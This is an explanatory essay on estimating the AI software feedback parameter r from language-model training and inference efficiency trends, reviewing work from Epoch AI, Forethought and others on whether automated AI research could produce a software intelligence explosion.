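# Estimating the AI software feedback parameter from language-model efficiency trends and research inputs at frontier labs

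## What the feedback parameter is and how two growth rates give an estimate

Economists use r for the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input (all research effort to date) doubles. Doubling cumulative research input makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. "Software" covers everything that improves an AI system other than more or faster chips: model architecture, training method, data quality, fine-tuning after the main training run, and the code and tools around the finished model.

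The feedback parameter matters because AI systems have begun to help with AI research. If they took over all of it while the stock of chips stayed fixed, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good concluded in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that this need not follow, since improvements may become harder to find or the loop may run short of some other input. Progress would accelerate without new chips if each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the one before, an outcome researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

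Much of the work on this question comes from Forethought and Epoch AI. Forethought is a research non-profit that studies the transition to a world with very capable AI systems. Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the computing power, algorithms and money behind AI and publishes estimates of their trends.

### A toy model of the loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Eth and Davidson, addresses the question with a toy model in which every AI researcher writes one paper a month and every paper represents the same small step of progress. The researchers' ability stays fixed, but each needs less compute as efficiency improves, so a doubling of efficiency lets twice as many run on the same chips. The model begins with one researcher, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers.

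The result then depends on how fast the number of papers needed for each doubling rises. The table shows two cases, one in which that number triples with each doubling and one in which it rises by half.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the price triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the price rises by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
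| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

The workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles. If the research needed for the next doubling of efficiency triples, that doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". If the research needed rises by only half, the next doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The dividing line is where the research needed exactly doubles each time, from 2 papers to 4 to 8. Efficiency then keeps doubling every two months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

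Both schedules involve diminishing returns. Research gets harder in the accelerating case too; it just gets harder more slowly than the workforce grows.

If each doubling takes m times as many papers as the one before, the running total of papers also ends up growing by a factor of m per doubling, so r is 1 divided by the base-2 logarithm of m. If the number of papers per doubling triples each time, r is about 0.63. If it rises by half each time, r is about 1.7, and if it doubles, r is exactly 1, which is the threshold.

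In the toy model's accelerating case, the months form a shrinking series (2 + 1.5 + 1.1 and so on) that adds up to eight, so efficiency reaches infinity eight months after AI takes over the research. No real system could do that. Forethought expects r to fall as software nears the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do, and to reach zero at those limits. No one knows how far away they are.

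Progress can be fast even when r is below one. Whether r is above or below one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but doesn't set the starting speed. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. With r at 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With r at 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

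### The law of motion

Real research does not come in identical papers, so the estimates rest on a more general equation from the economics of growth. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods from Epoch AI, apply it to software. In the notation that suits AI it reads:

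growth rate of S = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the level of software efficiency. Its growth rate is the proportional change per year, (dS/dt)/S.
- R is the research input at a given moment: the researchers at work and the computing power they use to test ideas.
- a is a constant that fixes the units and the overall speed.
- λ (lambda) is the stepping-on-toes parameter. It captures how much faster progress goes when more research happens in parallel. With λ at 1, twice the research gives twice the pace. With λ at 0.5, twice the research gives only 1.4 times the pace, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
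- β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. It captures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software improves. With β at 1, every doubling of S halves the pace that a given research effort can sustain.

Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that industries from farming to semiconductors needed ever more research to keep improving at the same rate, which implies a β above zero. If β were zero, a research team of constant size would produce constant growth forever, as Paul Romer assumed in an influential 1990 growth model.

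The law gives the threshold of one in two lines of algebra. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets up the case of full automation by making research input proportional to software efficiency: R = c · S, where c is the fixed stock of computing power that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this into the law gives

growth rate of S = a · c^λ · S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as S rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows. The ratio λ/β, which is the same r as before, therefore determines which happens. A larger supply of chips raises c and makes growth faster, but it doesn't change the exponent, so it cannot turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. Only a chip supply that keeps growing could do that.

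Cunningham and colleagues use a different measure, which is easy to confuse with r because its threshold is also one. It is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, summed over every route by which efficiency feeds back on itself. For the simple case above, the sum is (1 − β) + λ. It exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β, so it always agrees with r on whether acceleration is self-sustaining, but the two values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and the sum is 1.1. They also stress that neither parameter has to stay constant, so self-sustaining acceleration at one moment does not guarantee it later.

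### Why a ratio of growth rates estimates r

The parameter r describes how software responds to research, whether humans or AIs do the research. We can therefore estimate it from data on human research, even though nobody can observe λ and β directly and no AI lab has yet run on AI researchers alone. The method needs only the growth rates of software efficiency and research input.

Suppose both have grown at constant exponential rates, g_S for software and g_R for research. Taking logarithms of the law of motion gives

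ln(g_S) = ln(a) + λ · ln(R) − β · ln(S)

The left side is constant, because g_S is constant. The right side must therefore be constant too. Each year the term λ · ln(R) rises by λ · g_R, and the term β · ln(S) rises by β · g_S, so these two amounts have to cancel:

λ · g_R = β · g_S, and hence r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

Growth in research speeds up progress, and the growing difficulty of the problems slows it. A steady pace suggests that these effects balance, in which case the ratio of the two growth rates gives the ratio of λ to β, but not the value of either one. Economists used this calculation well before anyone applied it to AI, and Bloom and colleagues obtained a value of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole.

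The definition of r uses cumulative research, while g_R is the growth rate of current research, meaning this year's effort. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative and current research grow at the same rate. For example, if a field's yearly effort has always doubled every year and is 100 person-years this year, it will be 200 next year and 400 the year after. The effort before this year adds up to 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ..., or 100. The running totals are therefore 200, 400 and 800, which also double every year. In general, if effort grows at rate g_R, the total to date equals current effort divided by g_R. Because g_R is constant, the total grows at the same rate as current effort.

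That equality fails for a field that began recently. If the same research had started from nothing this year, the totals would be 100, 300 and 700. They would grow faster than the yearly effort at first and approach doubling each year only later.

The growth rates must be logarithmic for their ratio to count doublings. A quantity that doubles every T years has a log growth rate of ln(2)/T, or about 0.693/T, per year. A doubling time of six months gives 0.693/0.5, or about 1.39 per year.

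Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months and research input doubles every year. Their log growth rates are 1.39 and 0.69 per year, so r = 1.39/0.69 = 2. This matches the definition, since software efficiency doubles twice in the time research input doubles once. Dividing ordinary percentage growth rates would give the wrong value for r, because efficiency rises 300% in a year and research input rises 100%, a ratio of 3.

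The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of steady growth. If software progress is speeding up while the data are being gathered, the effect of growing research inputs outweighs the effect of rising difficulty, and g_S/g_R is lower than the true r. If progress is slowing, the ratio is too high. The error can last for years. For example, if λ and β are both 0.5, the true r is 1. With research inputs growing at 0.6 a year and software initially growing at 0.4, the ratio starts at 0.67. Three years later, software growth has risen only to about 0.5, and the ratio is 0.83.

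This concern applies to language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use OpenAI figures for 2022 to 2025, a period about as long as the one in the example. They assume a constant rate of software progress but consider the evidence for it weak. They think progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

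Erdil and colleagues call the ratio of growth rates the "naive" method and expect only rough estimates from it. With a detailed record of effort and results over time, researchers can use statistical methods to fit the law of motion and check how well it fits. Such records are rare, but computer chess has one because the developers of the open-source engine Stockfish log their tests and the gain from each update. For language models, the available figure is an average growth rate over several years, which is in effect a single data point and cannot be used to both calibrate the law and test it.

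The estimate of r also depends on what is measured. The law suits an output that grows exponentially when research does, so the chess work converts playing strength into the equivalent saving in computing time before applying the law. For inputs, a narrow measure such as the staff of a few leading projects starts from a low base and often grows much faster than a broad measure such as all researchers in the field. Dividing by faster input growth gives a smaller r, so two analysts with the same efficiency data can get estimates on either side of 1.

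### Labour-only returns

The paper-counting model leaves out experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas, which real AI research uses heavily. When the number of chips is fixed, better software can increase the supply of AI labour but not the number of chips available for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, therefore separates r from the labour-only returns, r_cog, which is the number of times software doubles per doubling of cumulative research labour when compute is held constant.

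In their model, the labour-only returns are r_cog = α · λ/β, where α is the weight of labour in total research input. Because α is between zero and one, r_cog is smaller than r. If r were 1.5 and α were 0.5, r_cog would be 0.75, and the loop would slow down even though r exceeds one. **In a software-only feedback loop, r_cog is the number to compare with one.** r can be used instead only if research needs no compute for experiments, as in the toy model, or if software improvements increase the effective amount of experimental compute as much as they increase the effective amount of labour.

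Dividing efficiency growth by growth in the number of researchers does not give r_cog, because experimental compute, which the calculation omits, grew in the same years and contributed to the same improvements. If compute and the number of researchers had grown at the same rate, the result would be the full r.

Labour-only returns (r_cog) also affect how sharply progress speeds up or slows down. In Forethought's August 2025 model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p · (1/r_cog − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p = λ · α. At r_cog = 1 the exponent is zero, so the pace is constant. At r_cog = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before if p is 1, and 90% as long if p is 0.3. Stronger stepping on toes (a lower λ) therefore makes the acceleration milder but doesn't prevent it.

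### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Software efficiency has two forms. Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and inference efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. OpenAI measured both for image recognition. The compute needed to run a system of constant quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train one fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 15 and 16 months, respectively, but the two forms may not improve at similar rates in other fields.

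The feedback loop in the toy model depends on inference efficiency, because the same chips can run more AI researchers when each one needs less compute. Most of the historical measurements, however, are of training efficiency, so Epoch AI warns that a value of r above one does not always have its usual meaning with such data.

Training efficiency still contributes to the feedback loop, but less directly. A developer who can train the same model with half the compute can instead use the full amount to train a more capable model, which may be more useful for research than a second copy of the old one. How much more useful has to be measured separately, because it can't be calculated from the ratio of two growth rates. An estimate based on inference efficiency doesn't need this measurement, but it assumes that AI researchers increase in number and not in ability.

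## How fast training efficiency has improved

Researchers who study training efficiency mostly measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run, so faster chips don't count as better software.

Outsiders have to reconstruct the trend from published models or their own experiments. Their estimates of the improvement range from about 1.1x to 60x a year, largely because they measure different things.

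### The regression on published models

Most later work starts from a figure by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected about 410 models from 226 papers, all scored on standard bodies of text (two sets of Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank). The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word or word fragment, so lower is better. For 231 of these models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they also had the publication date, number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights) and amount of training text.

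Later models in this set were both larger and better designed, and a plain comparison across years would mix the two effects. Ho and colleagues separated them with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, and added terms for the passage of time:

L = A · N^(−x) · e^(−u·t) + B · D^(−y) · e^(−v·t)

Here L is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. A and B are constants. The exponents x and y give the benefit of a larger model and of more text. The rates u and v give the yearly improvement that model size and text don't explain, all of which counts as better methods in the regression.

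A year of progress lowers the first term as much as growth of u/x in the number of parameters would, and the second term as much as growth of v/y in the amount of text. Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, so the two growth rates add up:

g = u/x + v/y

The fitted values give 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or about 0.96 a year, which is a doubling every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues refitted the equation on many resampled versions of the data and got a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That median is a log growth rate of 0.99 a year, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.85.

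The sum of u and v is better established than either one alone. Almost all of the measured gain is attributed to data, but neither u nor v differs significantly from zero. When resampling raises one, it tends to lower the other, and their sum is positive in about 95% of resamples.

Other versions of the equation give similar central values. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit give a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A cruder method, without a regression, is to measure how much less compute later models used to match an older one. The compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, halved every 5.9 months. The halving time was 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM, so the choice of reference model alone changes the rate by a factor of 2.5.

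The ratio used to estimate r assumes steady growth, and the evidence mildly supports this assumption. Ho and colleagues tested separately for a change in the rate of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was somewhat faster after each date, but the difference was large only for 2017. They think they have too little data to rule out a modest acceleration.

They are more cautious about the total. The trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but they observed no gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Compute and methods also improved together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Whitfill (2025), in a note on selection bias in such estimates, argues that correcting for this correlation could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Applied to the whole 22,000, that correction would lower the yearly rate only from about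 3.0 times to about 2.3, because it is spread over nine years.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

A regression can estimate a trend but can't identify which inventions produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, switched individual design choices back to older versions, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same loss.

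Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. With everything they tested combined, the modern design needed 7.9 times less compute than the older one. Multiplying the separate gains would have suggested 21.7 times, so adding up inventions one by one overstates their joint effect. They then took figures from other research for three things they had not tested:

- mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text (about 2 times)
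- better training data (about 3 times)
- better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into units (about 1.6 times)

That brought the total to about 76 times, which is some 290 times short of 22,000.

Their explanation is that some inventions help large training runs far more than small ones. The main case is the Transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 that underlies almost all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted this curve to each:

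L − 1.9 = k · C^(−s)

C is the training compute, k is a constant, and 1.9 is the lowest possible loss, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent s was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. The estimated advantage was about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. Much of that rise came from larger budgets, with no further change of architecture.

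A second invention of this kind is a better way to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training text. Kaplan scaling, an early OpenAI scaling law named after its lead author, put most of the extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the model and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change raised training efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. In a similar earlier calculation, Ho and colleagues got a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 for Google's much larger PaLM.

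Inventions that help equally at every scale contributed another factor of 2.6, bringing the total efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023 to about 3,360 times. That is 2.1 times a year, or a log rate of 0.74 a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total in log terms.

Cunningham and colleagues credit this study with slightly different rates, 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at frontier scale. The small-scale rate agrees with the experiments, from which Gundlach and colleagues put small-scale gains at no more than 100 times over 11 years, or 1.5 times a year. The frontier rate seems to come from the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain, 22,000 times over the same 11 years. Their experiments account for 2.1 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI,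 quotes a total gain of 6,930 times from the same study, apparently from an earlier version, which would be 2.2 times a year.

The frontier figure rests on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the authors fitted curves to data from about 10^16 FLOP upwards, then extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They also tested a gap between the two exponents that was 25% larger or smaller. If the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, the total efficiency gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times, which is a log rate of 0.56 to 0.95. Without that anchor, it ranges from 17 times to about two million. Few people have studied how to scale an LSTM well, and better tuning might narrow the gap between the exponents.

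A further problem with scale dependence is that the measured rate depends on the baseline model. Suppose a developer invents nothing new and keeps training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer design with ever more compute. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

### Training to the level of GPT-2

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This figure needs no extrapolation, but they give neither a source nor an interval for it. The decline works out to a factor of about 2.5 a year, or a log rate of 0.94, which is close to the regression's 0.99 even though the period is later and the method quite different.

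The 700-fold gain is hard to reconcile with the experiments. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the gain came entirely after the switch to that architecture, which is by far the largest factor in the account of Gundlach and colleagues. Dividing their total of 3,360 by the 352 for that switch leaves a gain of less than 10 times from everything else up to 2023. To reach 700, efficiency would have had to improve by a factor of more than 70 in the remaining three years, or over 4 times a year.

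Progress may have sped up that much after 2023, but other explanations are possible. Training time can fall even if FLOP does not, for example when better code makes fuller use of a chip. Faster chips would also shorten training if the comparison did not hold hardware constant. Better training data may also have contributed, and Gundlach and colleagues would not have measured its effect because they trained every model on the same web text.

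Differences in how data is counted also help explain the gap between the experiments and the regression. A model trained on cleaner text reaches a lower perplexity, and the regression counts that as efficiency. Ho and colleagues say they cannot separate better data from better use of data. The experiments' 3,360-fold total leaves out data and tokenizers. If both contributed as much as the literature suggests, they would add up to a factor of 5, which would close most of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and the regression's 22,000.

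Researchers disagree about how much of the efficiency gain comes from data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, though the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Millidge (2025) argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. The source of the gain matters for a feedback loop because a lab may be able to filter its training text only once. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could more easily keep supplying data for the later stages of training.

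### Estimates that include post-training

All the figures so far concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They omit post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or solve problems step by step, and the tools and prompting methods that developers add afterwards. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded these, and perplexity would not capture their effects well anyway, because a model can become much better at mathematics without predicting Wikipedia any better.

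The omission is large for recent models. Ho and Berg (2025), in an Epoch AI article that Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as 10 times more pretraining compute. At a rate of 0.99 a year, pretraining efficiency would take more than two years to improve that much. However, reasoning models take more compute to run, so part of the gain in training efficiency is offset by less efficient inference.

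Several estimates are meant to cover the whole training process. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli gives the log rate as 1.27, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61, which is about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026) puts the rate at 10-fold a year.

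A third estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho, Denain and colleagues, is that training efficiency improves about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. The paper places models on one capability scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks.

The central value is consistent with another result from the same work. According to Tadepalli, the work attributes 0.30 units of yearly capability growth to software and 0.27 to compute. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, software progress was equivalent to increasing compute about 5-fold a year.

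Analysts usually estimate software progress by working out how much capability should have risen because of extra compute and attributing the rest to software. Any error in the compute figures carries over into the software rate, and Cunningham and colleagues consider compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain. The estimates that cover post-training, where much of the recent progress lies, therefore use the weakest data.

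The highest figure, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. This figure measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model reached.

The table converts all these rates to log growth per year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Times per year | Log growth rate | Range of the log rate |
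|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, only gains that are equal at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 | 0.09 | none given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining, 2012–2023, with rough allowance for data | at most 1.5 | at most 0.42 | none given |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pretraining, 2012–2023, without data | 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.56–0.95 (sensitivity test) |
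| The same study as Cunningham and colleagues report it | Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5 | 0.92 | none given |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | 0.94 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining to a fixed perplexity, 2012–2023, with data | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.58–1.85 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole process | 3.5 | 1.27 | 0.67–3.61 (95% interval) |
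| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many benchmarks | 6 | 1.8 | 0–3.9 |
| Ho (2026) | Whole process | 10 | 2.3 | none given |
| MIRI | Catch-up to capabilities already reached | 16–60 | 2.8–4.1 | as shown |

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Frontier progress is the improvement in what a leading lab can get from the largest training runs of the day. It is slower than catch-up progress for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the research. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is attainable and roughly how others reached it, and it can train its model on text written by a stronger one. It can also target the benchmarks used to judge it, in which case the measured gain is larger than the real one.

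A lab whose AI researchers are trying to build the world's strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to how fast its best models would improve. They are more relevant to how much compute it would need to reproduce the AI researchers it already has, though that depends mainly on inference efficiency.

The slow progress at small scale and the fast catch-up rates measure different things, so they do not necessarily conflict, even though matching an old capability usually takes less compute than the frontier uses. The small-scale experiments used tiny training runs and measured how well models predicted text up to 2023. Catch-up estimates are based on the abilities of finished models, so they can include gains from data and post-training that the experiments leave out.

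### What would remain on a fixed stock of chips

In a software-only feedback loop, the raw compute available for the largest training run cannot grow, so the scale dependence of efficiency gains matters for the loop itself as well as for measurement. Counting only the 2.6-fold gain that is the same at every scale, Tadepalli gets a log rate of 0.09, about a tenth of the regression's estimate.

That estimate is probably too low as a forecast for fixed compute. A lab that stopped buying chips at the 2023 scale would still have gained a factor of several hundred by replacing LSTMs with Transformers, because its runs were already large enough to benefit. It would miss the further gain from using an existing design in a larger run.

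Cunningham and colleagues show how severe the limit could be with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A passes T, capability stays at T², so even a sudden leap in research would not raise capability until more chips arrived.

They also offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Labs may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected to keep scaling and had little reason to look for others. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could focus its research on getting more from runs of a given size, as academic groups already do to some extent. The historical trend can't show how fast efficiency would improve under those conditions, because training compute grew four to five times a year throughout.

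## How fast inference efficiency has improved

Inference efficiency determines how many automated researchers a lab can run on a fixed stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that number in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by dividing the tokens (word fragments) a developer can generate in a day by the tokens needed for one researcher's day of work. They put OpenAI's capacity at around 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. OpenAI's capacity would therefore support about 20 million automated researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

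If each token takes half as much compute, or each task takes half as many tokens, the same chips support twice as many researchers. Training efficiency is not linked so directly to the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume for simplicity that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

They also point out that existing estimates of r for AI research still use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for training and inference efficiency. They think a proper estimate would combine both. The main obstacle is a lack of data on inference. Outsiders can often work out a published model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, but companies rarely disclose how much compute their commercial models take to run. Most evidence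 on inference efficiency therefore comes from prices.

The figure of 20 million researchers also assumes that an AI system with expert-level research skills would cost about as much to run as current models, but it could cost far more. Forethought considers a case in which the first such systems must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and turning them into a large workforce would take further gains in inference efficiency.

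### What a price contains

The price of getting a model to do a task depends on the compute the task takes, the cost of that compute and the seller's markup. Multiplying the three gives the price, so their log growth rates add:

fall in price = gain in inference efficiency + gain in compute per dollar + fall in markup

Only the gain in inference efficiency counts as software progress. Compute per dollar rises as chips improve, but a fixed stock of chips doesn't improve. The markup can fall because competitors enter the market, and it is negative if a company sells below cost to win customers.

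For example, suppose the price of reaching some test score falls from $10 to $1 in a year. If the seller's profit was half the price at the start and a fifth of it at the end, the cost fell from $5 to $0.80, a factor of 6.25. If chips also delivered 1.3 times as much compute per dollar, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 4.8. In natural logs, the price decline of 2.30 is the sum of 1.57 from efficiency, 0.26 from hardware and 0.47 from lower markup. The markup term can be large for a while, but it can't continue for long, because the seller runs out of profit to cut.

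The price per token can also fall faster than the cost of completing a task. Developers charge by the token, and a reasoning model may use many times more tokens on a problem than an older model did. If the price per token falls tenfold and the model needs five times as many tokens, the cost of the task only halves.

### Estimates from prices

According to an early, informal analysis cited in Forethought's March 2025 report, the number of tokens a dollar buys, for models of equal performance, had doubled about every 3.6 months since November 2021. That is a tenfold gain every year, or a log rate of 2.3. The source appears to be *Welcome to LLMflation*, a 2024 post by Appenzeller for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is the only item on inference costs in Forethought's reference list.

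Forethought noted that cheaper hardware and lower profit margins had contributed to this trend, though it thought software probably accounted for the great majority of it. It considered a doubling time of about four months too fast for software alone, and the eight months from the regression on training efficiency too slow, because the regression leaves out post-training. It assumed six months, midway between the two, for both training and inference, which is a log rate of 1.39 per year.

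In Epoch AI's data, the price of LLM inference at a fixed capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score (Cottier et al., 2025, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, as reported by Tadepalli). These are natural-log rates of 2.2 and 6.8 a year. Better hardware explains little of that spread, since the same chips serve every benchmark.

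Tadepalli attributes part of these declines to developers spending more compute on training to save compute on inference. One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Another is overtraining, in which a small model is trained on much more text than would minimize the training compute needed to reach its level of performance. Both produce a small model that performs like a larger one but takes less compute to run. According to Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), whom Tadepalli cites, using 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces inference compute about tenfold.

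*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, comes closest to measuring inference efficiency, and Tadepalli uses it as his primary source. They studied the price of reaching fixed scores on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. To isolate the software contribution, they used open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and removed the effect of better hardware. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price fairly close to cost.

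Hardware compute per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and software improved efficiency by a further factor of about 3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the software factor was 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). This is a log rate of 1.17 a year (0.43 to 1.91), or a doubling every seven months. With the hardware gain included, the price fell by a factor of about 4.2 a year, much more slowly than in the slowest of Epoch AI's trends.

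The software rate on GPQA Diamond is half the rate in Forethought's early source. Hardware accounts for about 0.26 of the 1.14 difference. The rest could reflect falling markups, but the two analyses also cover different models and years, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

The estimate also rests on a small number of open-weight models from between April 2024 and November 2025, and the rate depends strongly on the chosen score. As with the catch-up estimates, developers may have optimized their models for the test. The leading labs' models may follow a different trend, and their prices would be weaker evidence of that trend because the labs set their own margins.

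The hardware adjustment also doesn't remove efficiency gains from extra training compute. Under Villalobos and Atkinson's tradeoff between training and inference compute, a developer who used all of the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute to make inference more efficient would cut inference compute by a factor of 2.1 to 4.5 a year without any new ideas. The measured factor of 3.22 falls within that range. The actual contribution is probably smaller because developers use much of the growth to build stronger models, but any part of the trend that depends on growing training compute would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

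The choice between raw and adjusted rates greatly affects estimates of how fast an automated workforce could grow. Chan and colleagues calculate that the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold "over months or years", whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The expansion would take about eight months at Epoch AI's fastest price trend, about two years at its slowest, and almost four years at the software-only rate of 1.17. These times assume a constant rate, so they ignore any effect of the larger workforce on the pace of research.

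### Converting training gains into inference gains

A gain in training efficiency usually also makes inference more efficient, but not always by the same factor. Forethought argues in its August 2025 paper that, following the reasoning in DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a fourfold gain in training efficiency raises inference efficiency two- to fourfold.

Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while the compute needed to generate a token depends mainly on N. The Chinchilla rule scales the two together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a developer who needs only a quarter of the training compute would halve both the model and the text, and the smaller model needs half as much compute to generate each token.

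Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Better methods then achieve the same performance with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The effect on running costs depends on where the saving comes from, as the table shows.

| Where the saving comes from | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain in inference efficiency |
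|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | none |
| Half the model size and half the text | 50 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^23 | 2 times |
| A quarter of the model size, same text | 25 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^23 | 4 times |
| Same model size, a quarter of the text | 100 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^23 | none |

In the last case, better data lets the model learn as much from less text, which reduces the compute needed to train the model but not to run it. This is outside Forethought's range, and it may not be rare if most of the historical gain came from data, as the regression tentatively suggests.

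A lab can still use such a gain to make inference more efficient, by overtraining a smaller model with the saved compute. If the lab has four times the training compute to spare, the exchange rate from Villalobos and Atkinson implies that this reduces inference compute by a factor of two to four, the same as Forethought's range. But the lab can't then use the same gain to train a stronger model.

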